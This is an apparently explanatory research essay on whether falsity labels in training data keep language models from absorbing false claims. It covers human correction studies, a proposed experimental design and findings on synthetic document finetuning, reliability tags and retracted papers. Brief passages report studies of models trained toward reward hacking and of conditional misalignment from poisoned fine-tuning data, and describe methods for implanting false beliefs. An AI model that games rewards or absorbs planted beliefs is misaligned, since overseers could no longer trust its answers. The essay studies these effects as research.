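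In a second experiment, some participants saw a claim twice with question marks in place of a verdict and learned only on its third appearance that it was false. Twenty minutes later, older adults called 35% of these claims true, compared with 24% of the false claims they had seen only once. Repeating a claim without its mark therefore made older adults more likely to call it true within minutes, while repeating both together had helped over a similar period. Younger adults also remembered late verdicts less well, but showed no particular bias towards answering "true".

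Results like these led to advice against repeating myths when correcting them. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) warned that restating false information makes it easier to accept later, and recommended making the true information as easy to process as possible. Later work has mostly not found that corrections backfire in this way. Wahlheim and colleagues cite four studies in which repeating a myth while correcting it did not raise belief above its starting level.

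This doesn't directly contradict the 2005 experiment, which compared three warnings with one and did not measure what participants believed beforehand. They could have believed the claims more after three warnings than after one, but still no more than they did at the start. In an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, repeating false headlines made them more credible even when they were labelled false. A label can evidently leave some of the effect of repetition in place, even if corrections seldom increase belief in a false claim overall.

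### How long does a correction last?

The strongest evidence of decay comes from surveys of several thousand people in the United States and Great Britain during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers randomly gave respondents either four fact-checks of myths, such as the claim that antibiotics cure the disease, or four unrelated articles. The fact-checks immediately lowered respondents' accuracy ratings for the myths by about 30% in the United States and 45% in Britain. By the next survey, roughly one month later in the United States and two months later in Britain, the difference between the groups was no longer measurable. Having read the fact-checks before did not make a second reading more effective.

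Belief in the myths had returned to the level among people who never saw the fact-checks, but not above it. The news was full of true and false claims about the virus in the meantime, so the respondents may have picked up the myths again rather than forgotten the corrections, and the surveys can't show which happened.

Laboratory studies usually find slower or less complete decay. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* describes a 2017 study in which Swire and colleagues corrected common myths. Belief in the myths drifted back towards its original level, more so after longer delays and in older adults. Swire-Thompson and colleagues later asked people to rate their belief in statements before a correction, just after it and a month later. Belief rose again most among people who didn't remember the correction, but it never exceeded the original ratings.

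*You don't have to tell a story!* (2020), a registered report on corrections to news-like accounts, also found that corrections did less to reduce reliance on misinformation after a delay. Scores on a memory test fell from 0.81 to 0.62 over the same interval. Ordinary forgetting seems enough to explain both declines. It can't be the only reason corrections fall short, though, because corrected misinformation still had a small influence on people's reasoning.

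Wahlheim and colleagues asked participants to rate the accuracy of 48 true and false headlines, then showed them corrections of some of the false ones. A false headline might say that petrol prices had risen 25% when they had risen 15%. A correction could repeat the false detail with a label, give the true detail, or show both in turn. Participants rated the headlines again immediately afterwards, and once more after a week (351 people) or a month (369 people). Each time, they also said whether they remembered a correction.

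Belief in the corrected headlines rose again over both intervals but stayed below belief in uncorrected false headlines. In the one-week experiment, belief rose as people's recognition of the corrections declined, which suggests that they had forgotten the corrections and were not simply ignoring them. But belief could also influence recognition, since someone who finds a headline convincing may infer that nobody corrected it.

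In the team's pilot study, people remembered a correction best when it showed both the false and the true detail, and worst when it only labelled the false one. Corrections with both details stayed on screen twice as long as the others, which may explain some of their advantage. Viewing time cannot explain why people remembered a true detail alone better than a labelled false one, because both appeared for eight seconds.

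Belief in a false claim doesn't always return after a correction. In *Debriefing works* (2023), researchers showed about 1,500 people fabricated news stories and then told them the stories were made up. At a later follow-up, the average truth rating of fabricated stories had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6. People rated the stories they had seen before at 18.9 and new fabricated stories at 22.1, although familiarity should have made the repeated ones seem truer. Most of the fall therefore also occurred for stories that no one had retracted, which suggests that the debriefing mainly made people more suspicious of such stories in general. Only the remaining gap of about three points, a very small effect, can be due to people remembering that a particular story was false.

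## How would one measure whether the label fades first in a model?

The debriefing study could separate memory for a retraction from general suspicion only because participants also rated fabricated stories that nobody had retracted. A test on a language model needs comparison groups for the same reason. These are easier to set up with models than with people, because a researcher can copy a model exactly and train each copy differently.

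### Four copies of one model

For the cake claim, the researcher would make four copies of a chat model and train them for the same number of steps:

- The first copy gets no documents about the claim, only ordinary web text in their place.
- The second gets the unlabelled documents, which say that cakes bake at 450°F.
- The third gets the same documents with a falsity label.
- The fourth gets documents that state the correction, 350°F, and never mention the false figure.

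All four then go through identical further training, on the same chats and code in the same order, and the researcher tests them at the same steps.

The fourth copy helps separate the label's effect from that of the competing claim, which a warning also teaches when it gives the right temperature. If the label's effect fades at the same rate as that of the correction documents, the competing claim may account for most of the label's effect. An invented company would suit this comparison better than cakes, where the correction has little left to change.

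Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used a two-copy version of this design to measure how much a single document changes a model. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced about 0.14% of the text with their own documents. They inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. For comparison, they used the institute's original run, which had the same random seed but none of the replacements. Before a document appeared in training, the two runs gave it almost the same probability, as expected if the document is the only difference between them.

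The documents left out of training were essential for comparison, because research papers that neither run had trained on still became more probable in the treated run, by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). Training on a particular paper added only another 0.023, so most of its apparent effect came from training on similar papers. In the cake experiment, the labelled copy might likewise become more sceptical of all surprising statements. Asking about comparable false claims that appear in none of the documents would show how much of the label's effect is specific to cakes.

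Testing the model repeatedly during training also matters, because a single test at the end can miss fading. At the end of the run, early and late documents seemed to have equally strong effects. The intermediate checkpoints (saved versions of the model) showed that the early documents had a much larger effect at first, when the learning rate was high, and then lost most of it.

A design that needs less compute would implant many claims in one model, label half of them, and compare how belief changes in the two halves. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies this kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences, to memorised text. The method assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without the treatment. This assumption is doubtful for a generic label, since training on the labelled claims could change how the model treats the unlabelled ones.

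### Content effect and label effect

Let $p$ be the belief rate, the share of answers that agree with the false claim, and let $b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its log-odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a belief rate of 50%, and log-odds of −2 to about 12%. With $t$ counting steps of further training, the content effect and the label effect are

$$C(t) = b_{\text{unlabelled}}(t) - b_{\text{none}}(t), \qquad L(t) = b_{\text{unlabelled}}(t) - b_{\text{labelled}}(t).$$

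The label fades faster than the content if $L(t)/L(0)$ is smaller than $C(t)/C(0)$, because a smaller share of its original effect remains. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale to measure retention in models taught invented facts one after another, with 0 for the original model and 1 for the model just after it learned a fact. Both effects must be clearly above zero at the start, so the ratios can't be used for a label that never worked.

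Subtracting one definition from the other gives

$$b_{\text{labelled}}(t) - b_{\text{none}}(t) = C(t) - L(t).$$

This difference affects users of the labelled model. It depends on how much each effect shrinks in absolute terms, whereas "fades faster" refers to proportional shrinkage. The label can therefore fade faster than the content even if its effect shrinks by a smaller absolute amount.

### Faster fading with and without a rise in belief

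A simple formula shows how. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to a real model. Assume that belief without any documents stays constant at $b_0$, that the content adds $M$ to the log-odds at first, that the label takes away $D$, and that both effects decay exponentially:

$$b_{\text{labelled}}(t) = b_0 + M e^{-t/\tau_m} - D e^{-t/\tau_d}.$$

The constants $\tau_m$ and $\tau_d$ are the numbers of steps after which about 37% of each effect remains. This is the differential decay that Pratkanis and colleagues proposed for people, written as an equation. The slope of belief is

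$$\frac{db_{\text{labelled}}}{dt} = \frac{D}{\tau_d} e^{-t/\tau_d} - \frac{M}{\tau_m} e^{-t/\tau_m},$$

and at $t = 0$ this is positive only if $D/\tau_d > M/\tau_m$. Belief rises at first only if the label is losing more log-odds per step than the content is.

With $b_0 = -2$, $M = D = 3$, $\tau_m = 10{,}000$ and $\tau_d = 2{,}000$, the label completely cancels the content at the start, so the labelled copy gives the false answer 12% of the time, just like the copy without documents. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $t = \ln 5 \,/\, (1/2{,}000 - 1/10{,}000)$, or about 4,000 steps, where belief reaches 40%. After that, little of the label's effect remains, and belief falls as the content fades. With the batches of eight documents that Slocum and colleagues typically used, 4,000 steps cover 32,000 documents.

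If the label starts weaker, at $D = 0.3$, and nothing else changes, it still fades five times as fast as the content, but $D/\tau_d$ is now only half of $M/\tau_m$. Belief starts at 67% and falls throughout.

| Steps of further training | Unlabelled | Strong label ($D=3$) | Weak label ($D=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 12% | 67% |
| 2,000 | 61% | 34% | 59% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 40% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
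| 20,000 | 17% | 17% | 17% |

With these decay rates, belief rises only if the label starts at more than a fifth of the content's strength. So a steady fall in belief in the labelled copy doesn't show that the label lasted. The timing of the tests also matters, because someone who tested the strongly labelled copy only at the start and after 20,000 steps would find belief at 12% and 17% and miss nearly all of the rise.

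A rise in belief does not prove that the label fades faster either. If the label overshoots, so that $D$ is larger than $M$, belief starts below the level of the copy without documents and climbs back towards it even when both effects fade at the same rate, as in the boomerang pattern from the persuasion experiments. But if belief in the labelled copy rises from a starting point at or above that level, then under the formula $\tau_d$ must be smaller than $\tau_m$.

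The result would be easiest to interpret if the label exactly cancelled the content at first, which Gruder and colleagues also required of a discounting cue. $L(0)$ then equals $C(0)$, and the label fades faster if and only if the labelled copy's belief rises above that of the copy without documents. This conclusion doesn't assume exponential decay, and it holds whether the researcher measures belief in percentages or in log-odds.

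### How to test what a model believes

A model can repeat a claim when asked and ignore it everywhere else, so measuring belief takes more than the single number used so far. Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. They test whether the model applies the claim in related contexts, maintains it when challenged, and represents it as true in its internal activations.

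The direct tests use open questions, such as how hot the oven should be, or a choice between one true and one false option. In a harder version, the model reads long descriptions of both the real and the invented world and must pick the correct one. For open questions, a second model judges whether each answer fits the true or the false claim, and the researchers drop ambiguous answers. Dropping them is risky in a test over time, because further training could make a model hedge more often and so change which answers count. On questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the original model declined to answer about 50% of the time and the fine-tuned one 20%. Counting ambiguous answers and refusals separately would reveal such a change.

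Indirect tests never mention the claim. The model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's yearly maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature.

To challenge a belief, the team told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. These tests catch what direct questions miss. A model told to *pretend* that a false claim was true did well on the open and two-option questions, but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers. Another model, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law in physics problems but could call it false when reviewing someone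 else's text.

Challenges that supply evidence are harder to interpret. A web search result supporting the false claim moved the untrained model toward it about as far as a contradicting result moved the trained models away from it. Such a test partly measures how readily a model defers to its prompt, and later chat training alone could easily change that tendency.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 general-knowledge items and then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a claim as believed only if the probe classified both the false version as true and the true version as false. Models that had only been given the claim in a prompt also tended to pass this test, although they often gave the claim up in debate, so a standard probe isn't enough on its own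 to show that a model believes a claim.

The team's stricter probe used 60 topics: 20 implanted falsehoods, 20 implanted truths and 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained it on 59 topics at a time and tested it on the one left out. It picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, though not the most plausible ones. The probe could have been responding to some other peculiarity of the training documents, such as their frequent expressions of surprise, so this result doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods.

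Probes also need care because later training can shift all of a model's representations together. A measure from *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) would help. It subtracts the probe's average score for the false statements from its average for the true ones, then divides the result by the spread of scores on unrelated prompts. A researcher could track this margin across checkpoints, preferably retraining the probe at each one.

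Different tests can disagree about the same model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned models on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The models then wrote wrong answers to new questions, yet their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the true ones. The probe also became less accurate at distinguishing the kind of answer the models had trained on from the truth. Similarly, the models that Sutradhar and Roger trained to accept facts inside a tag came close to document-trained models on some belief tests and fell short on others. $C$ and $L$ should therefore be calculated separately for each test, because averaging the tests could hide a label that had stopped affecting direct answers but still affected the other results.

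Behavioural tests may not predict how a belief will affect later training, even when the model does well on all of them. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as acceptable. The model endorsed this view when questioned directly, in related tasks and when challenged. If it had held the view as deeply as it seemed to, learning to reward hack should not have made it misbehave more widely. But after reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. An instruction in the training prompts that framed hacking as acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

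For a harm tag, the rate of the tagged behaviour replaces the belief rate, and the definitions of $C$ and $L$ stay the same.

### What can distort the comparison

Percentages mislead when belief is near 0% or 100%. For example, the copy without documents might give the false answer 12% of the time, the labelled copy 88% and the unlabelled copy 98%. In log-odds, the content effect is about 6 and the label effect is about 2. If further training halves both, the unlabelled copy falls to about 73% and the labelled copy to 50%. The gap between them has grown from 10 percentage points to about 23, so the label seems to have become stronger even though its effect in log-odds has halved. Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert (2014), in *Measuring forgetting*, describe the same problem in human memory tests, where scores close to the maximum or minimum make forgetting look slower than it is.

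Log-odds are overly sensitive at the extremes. If 99 of 100 answers are false instead of 98, the log-odds rise by 0.7, and if all 100 are false, they are infinite. Measuring the probabilities that the model assigns to a true and a false option avoids this problem, because they vary smoothly even when the chosen answer never changes.

Research on human memory has not settled which scale is right. *To-be-forgotten information shows more relative forgetting over time than to-be-remembered information* argues for proportional rates, after absolute and proportional analyses of the same data gave different results. But in *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting*, a power function and a logarithmic function gave different answers on whether people forget more deeply processed material at a different rate. The paper attributes this to the power function, whose slope depends on the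 starting level. Adding or removing documents until the label just cancels the content would avoid much of this dispute. However, the adjustment may itself change the rate of forgetting, a problem Elliott and colleagues raise about matching people's initial learning.

$L(t)$ can also fall without the label wearing off. If the label prevents the model from storing the claim at all, the labelled copy stays level with the copy without documents. $L(t)$ then equals $C(t)$ at every step, and both shrink as the *unlabelled* copy forgets, even though the labelled copy has not changed. If the model instead stores a fixed fraction of the content despite the label, the two effects still shrink in proportion. Equal ratios are therefore expected if the label acts only while the model trains on the documents. A faster fall in $L$ suggests that the model stored more of the claim than its early answers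 showed.

The model's answers alone can't show whether it stored the claim. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model failed every question about a fact it had learned earlier. In the median case, a sentence stating that fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. The same measurement on the labelled copy, taken right after training on the documents, would show whether the false claim had left a trace. It wouldn't show whether the model believed the claim, since a model can also learn to predict a sentence it treats as false.

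The label may also stay in memory without influencing answers. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that avoided some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules but could still interpret them in a prompt, and lost this ability only after far more training. A researcher should therefore also ask the model whether it has seen the cake claim marked as false. If it answers yes and still recommends 450°F, the model has retained the label, but the label no longer influences its answer.

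The wording of the prompts can also determine the result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. The cake model might similarly answer 350°F in an ordinary chat and 450°F when the prompt looks like one of the training documents. Each test should include both kinds of prompt, with and without the warning, because an apparent change in belief might otherwise be only a change in which cues elicit the claim.

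Forgetting need not be exponential. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes it with a power law, in which the proportional rate of loss slows over time. Right-or-wrong scores can follow a different curve, because an answer changes only once the memory behind it drops below some threshold. In *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, people's scores fell from 95.8% to 91.3% and then to 65.8%, with the loss speeding up. A researcher could avoid choosing a formula by measuring separate half-lives for $L$ and $C$. *ForgetBench* (2026) defines a half-life as the first point at which retention drops to half its initial level.

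The number of steps is a rough measure of further training. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to match search queries to web pages. Some pairs were remembered as well as pairs from later in training, even after about 5,900 further steps, because the learning rate had been low and those steps changed little. The sum of the learning rate over all steps is a better measure. In the same project, models tested partway through a training round scored 57–61%, against 64.1% at the end, once the learning rate had come down. A tester could allow for this by copying the model at each checkpoint and finishing the copy's training at a declining learning rate.

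The choice of claims can make the label seem to fade when it hasn't. A researcher might reasonably keep only the claims on which the label worked at first, since it can't fade where it never worked. But some of those claims will have passed by luck, and their label effect will look smaller on a second test even if nothing has changed. The 1978 persuasion results had a similar flaw. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the claims with one set of questions, measure $L(0)$ with another, and repeat the whole experiment with several random seeds.

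## Does a falsity label change what a model learns from a document?

If the 450°F claim is as firmly established in the labelled copy of the cake model as in the unlabelled copy, $L(0)$ is zero and there is no label effect to fade. Slocum and colleagues found almost no label effect when they put disclaimers on their training documents.

They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on their usual 40,000 documents about one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web texts. They grouped the false claims by how implausible a model would find them before training. "Egregious" claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradict basic knowledge. "Subtle" claims, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air, are technical falsehoods that sound reasonable. The remaining claims were invented news from before or after the model's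 knowledge cutoff, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025.

Both the generic warning and the longer, claim-specific one reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The team then tried to make the warning harder to overlook, for example by announcing "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and got the same result.

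They also trained the model on invented chats, in case a chat model is more critical of text in the format it normally answers in. In these chats the assistant repeated the false claim, and the warning came at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. Again, only belief in the egregious claims fell, and it fell slightly more when the warning was in the user's message.

The model could identify these warnings when asked, so Slocum and colleagues suggest that it either doesn't use this ability during training or understands that the documents are false and absorbs their claims anyway, though the experiments don't show which. The team also tried first training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method, synthetic document finetuning, but it still came to believe the false claims as readily as before.

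### How much could these tests have missed?

The labels may have affected belief in plausible claims in a way the tests couldn't easily detect. After 40,000 documents, belief in such claims is close to its maximum on direct questions, so a change in log-odds has little effect on the percentage. A label that lowers the log-odds of belief by 1 would reduce belief from 98% to about 95%, but from 70% to about 46%. The same label could therefore appear to work on egregious claims, which are harder to implant, but not on plausible ones.

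However, the model's prior knowledge could also explain this result. The model has already learned strong reasons to reject an inverse cube law of gravity, which are consistent with the warning, but no such reasons to reject an invented news event.

Training on fewer documents would help separate the two explanations. Slocum and colleagues found that belief typically appears between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. In that range, a label's effect on plausible claims would be easier to detect. A smaller set would also be more realistic, because few false claims appear in 40,000 separate documents that all treat them as fact.

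The wording of the label may also matter. In an informal fine-tuning test on a single claim, attributing the document to a known fiction author or having a credible expert call it false reduced belief considerably more than stating that the document was false, possibly because pretraining data contain a lot of fiction and expert rebuttals but few documents that open by denying their own contents. However, the tester later attributed the result largely to differences in phrasing, since any mention of athletics or medals seemed to have a large effect. The model may also have learned to disbelieve that one claim without learning anything about how to treat fiction or expert opinion.

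### Telling the model to pretend

One condition did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats that opened with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The prompt listed the false facts, labeled them as false, and instructed the model to pretend they were true when talking to the user. The assistant then repeated the false claims in the chats, as in the other experiments. When the researchers removed the system prompt and questioned the model normally, it did not believe the claims, whether egregious or plausible.

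The same instruction worked less well on documents than in the chats, where it had prevented belief in all cases. Placed above each document, it completely prevented belief in the egregious claims. On the harder test, which compares full descriptions of the real and invented worlds, it lowered belief substantially but did not prevent it entirely.

Slocum and colleagues think the instruction to pretend changes which part of the model the training affects. If the model is playing a role when it repeats the false claim, training may strengthen the role and leave the model's ordinary, truthful character unchanged. With a disclaimer alone, the model has no role for training to strengthen instead. This would explain why the chat format wasn't enough without the instruction, and why the instruction worked better in chats, where the assistant has a character to play.

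The team inferred this from the model's answers, and other explanations would also fit. In a separate experiment, they found that a model merely told in its prompt to pretend already gives the false answer to direct questions, so training on such chats may have taught it little more. Research on inoculation prompts is based on a similar idea. The system prompt also contained the false facts, so the model could copy them from there and had less need to store them in its weights.

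Neither of these alternatives is sufficient by itself, though. The longer disclaimer on the documents also summarised the false story, which should have made the text below it easier to predict, yet the model still learned the plausible claims. Training on chats that list the false facts and label them false, but contain no instruction to pretend, would help show whether that instruction is essential.

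The instruction to pretend is the paper's most useful condition for studying fading. It had a large initial effect on both plausible and egregious claims, so a developer could train the model further and see whether the effect lasts.

### Naming a claim is not the same as doubting it

A model's ability to name the false claim it was trained on does not necessarily mean it kept a record that the claim was false. Slocum and colleagues tested models trained on documents that carried no disclaimer. They told each model that it had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what that might be. Some models named the implanted claim, or at least its subject. One model, trained on documents about US regulators' approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug.

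But when the researchers said the information was *true*, the models named the implanted claim about equally often. They were probably naming whatever their recent training had made most prominent, whether or not they considered it true. Adding ordinary web text to the training data, along with the neutral opening tag, almost eliminated the effect.

This is a problem for the test suggested earlier, asking the model whether it has seen the cake claim marked as false, because a "yes" could just mean that the claim is familiar. The researcher should also ask whether the model has seen the claim marked as true, and compare its answers with those of a model trained on the unlabelled documents.

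### Can a model learn to use a reliability tag?

Training can teach a model to learn less from sources that have been unreliable, at least in an artificial setting. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, with an experiment that first circulated in 2023. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, in two stages to see whether the first stage changed how the model learned in the second.

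1. The researchers took 4,000 famous people, wrote six questions about each, and replaced most of the names with random aliases. Cleopatra might become "xyz".
2. They wrote short definitions linking an alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters that meant nothing to the model beforehand.
3. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions with answers, as separate examples. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers. The model might read that xyz was Cleopatra, and elsewhere that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched. The model might read that abc was Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK.
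4. In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. There were no questions and answers about these people, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition could be trusted.
5. Finally, the researchers asked questions about the new aliases, and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person named in the definition.

The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions, each with new tags and aliases. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. Yet the training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both about equally well. A tag can evidently reduce how far a model relies on a statement without making it worse at reproducing that statement.

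The strength of the effect depended on how accurate the tags were in the first stage. When a tag was unrelated to whether a definition was right, the model ignored it. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag, so a definition's source mattered more than whether it agreed with the answers.

The tag's effect also depended on its position. On the direct question about names, the effect appeared when the tag came before the person's name but not when it came at the end of the definition. On questions like those used in training, a tag at the end still had an effect, but a weaker one. This fits the earlier point that a warning at the end comes too late for a model that processes text from left to right. In people, by contrast, a late cue suppressed a message more strongly at first.

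The effect was stronger in larger models and became noticeable at about a billion parameters. Much smaller models with no pretraining also showed it on a simplified number task, and an image classifier showed it too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues credit Allen-Zhu and Li with the related finding that placing a fixed string before the more useful training documents helps a model answer questions about them.

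In the second stage, the researchers also included definitions with a tag the model had never seen. On the direct question about names, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. This does not fit a simple explanation based on trust, and the researchers could not explain it. When they combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag. The two-stage result therefore shows that the model distinguished between the two tags, but not that it had learned to give extra weight to definitions with the reliable one.

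### What the tag does inside the model

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two mechanisms, which could both be at work. The first is that the weight changes from training on the definition of xyz may also affect the model's answers about xyz. After the first stage, the gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with the gradients for the matching answers, so training on those definitions also did more to teach the answers. The effect shrank with larger batches and disappeared when each step covered nearly all the data. But the model's general performance fell as well, so the batch-size result is weak evidence about the cause.

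The other mechanism is that the model may store definitions with the two tags somewhat differently and learn to retrieve only the reliable kind when it answers. To test a version of this idea, the researchers trained a simple probe to read the tag from the model's activations while it answered a question. The probe failed when the definitions were in the standard order. So the model probably does not recall the tag and then decide whether to trust the definition, although it could still retrieve one kind of definition more readily than the other.

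These mechanisms suggest different outcomes after further training. If the tag made the model learn less from the definition, there may be little content to recover. But if the model stored the content and failed to retrieve it, further training that changed retrieval might make it accessible. A third stage of training on unrelated text could help distinguish these mechanisms.

### Why did the tags work when the disclaimers did not?

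In the first stage of the tag experiment, using the tags improved the model's predictions. If the model relied on a definition with the unreliable tag, it predicted the answers wrongly and its loss rose. In the disclaimer experiments, no training example contradicted the labelled documents, so a model that treated the false claim as true predicted the training data as well as one that followed the warning at the top of the document.

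Pretraining might have served as the first stage for ordinary words such as "false", because statements that follow them usually disagree with other text. A small experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues gives this some support. They skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model was better at naming the person behind an alias after "is" statements than after "is not" statements. But the wording made no such difference on questions about those people's lives, such as which country they had lived in. Pretraining had given the model some sensitivity to negation, but that sensitivity did not extend to everything the model inferred from the statements.

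Slocum and colleagues also used more training, repeating a single claim across tens of thousands of varied documents, while the tag experiment used a short definition for each alias. A weak tendency to discount marked text could affect what a model learns from a short definition but make little difference across 40,000 documents. To test whether learned tags still work with this much repetition, researchers could first teach a model to distrust a marker, then add that marker to documents like those about cakes.

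### A tag that makes false facts believable

Sutradhar and Roger tried the opposite by training models to accept whatever appears inside a tag. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each training example had a fact inside a tag in the system prompt, followed by a document that treated the fact as true. They calculated the loss only on the document. They then put a false fact that the model had never trained on inside the tag and asked the model about it.

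On simple questions about such facts, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 different facts, and to 0.86 after 10,000. So a model can learn a general rule about what a tag means if it sees the tag with enough different claims. The disclaimer experiments lacked this variety because they implanted one claim at a time. However, the false facts in the tag study were in the prompt when the model was questioned. The study shows that a tag can change how a model reads its prompt, which is easier than changing what it learns from training documents that are not in the prompt.

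A model could also act on a fact while still treating it as false internally. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the model into the words they would make the model most likely to output. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". The figures below are average counts at the end of the tag, just after the model has read the fact.

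| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |

The original model's activations carried a sign that false facts were false, and training on the tag almost entirely removed it. Training on ordinary documents did the same, but mainly for the fact they described. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave similar results, so the change was not just due to the lens failing to read the new activations. The same measurement on the labelled cake model could show whether the disclaimer left any internal sign of falsity, even if the model answered 450°F.

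Learning to trust tagged text also made the models less sceptical of untagged text, though to a lesser degree. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. With the tag, it was close to zero.

Fewer falsity words did not always mean a firmer belief. Sutradhar and Roger told the models twice that they were wrong and measured how often they still asserted the false fact. The original model did so in 0.6% of conversations, and the model trained on the tag did so in 47%. But within the trained model, the number of falsity words for a fact did not predict whether the model would give that fact up. An extra stage of reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. After this stage, the model still asserted the false fact in 55% of conversations,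 and it was more likely to give up facts with more falsity words. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this stage may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without strengthening its belief in the facts.

The learning rate determined whether belief remained tied to the tag. At the rate the researchers chose, belief in false facts rose only when the tag was present. At two and four times that rate, it also rose without the tag. Falsity labels may work similarly, with a low learning rate keeping a claim tied to its warning and a high one making it a general belief, but this experiment did not test them.

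Training on documents that confidently present false things as true can also make a model more likely to treat made-up things as real. When asked whether various made-up minerals, rivers and companies were real or fictional, the original model gave them an average probability of 0.008 of being real. After training on documents about a single false fact, the average rose to 0.343, compared with 0.116 for the model trained on the tag. A label that blocked belief in one claim could still leave this wider damage in place, so researchers should test for both.

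### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it attaches a kind of falsity label to it. A retraction doesn't always mean that the findings are false, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism or ethical violations, but it gives readers a reason not to rely on the paper. Language models may train on the paper, news reports about it and the retraction notice, so retractions provide a rough natural test of whether labels change what a model learns.

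Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*) gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 widely discussed papers, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or under suspicion, and asked it to rate each paper's quality 30 times. None of ChatGPT's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On a scale of one to four stars, 73% of the papers averaged between three and four.

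The researchers also accidentally submitted two papers with retraction notices in place of their abstracts. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. Two cases are only weak evidence, but they fit the disclaimer experiments, where the model could use a warning in its input.

They then took 61 claims from retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical problems, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. One claim, about the earliest known species of cheetah, rested on a forged fossil and came from a paper retracted in 2012.

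The model consistently doubted five of the claims, including three about ivermectin, face masks and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. The web contains many rebuttals of claims on these subjects, and OpenAI may have added safeguards for them. Either could have influenced the model more than the retraction notices did.

A model might have learned about a retraction but not mention it when asked about the paper's quality, so Thelwall (2026) asked about retraction directly. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* tested three open models, without web access, on 161 prominent papers retracted well before the models' training data ended.

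| Model | Retracted papers it recognised as retracted |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 12% |

The models wrongly called papers retracted only about 0.1% of the time, so their correct answers were not random guesses. All three identified the same 14 of the 161 papers, when chance would have produced at most about one such overlap. The models had retained some information about these retractions, but they often got the details wrong. Gemma, for example, attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, while the official notice cited the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

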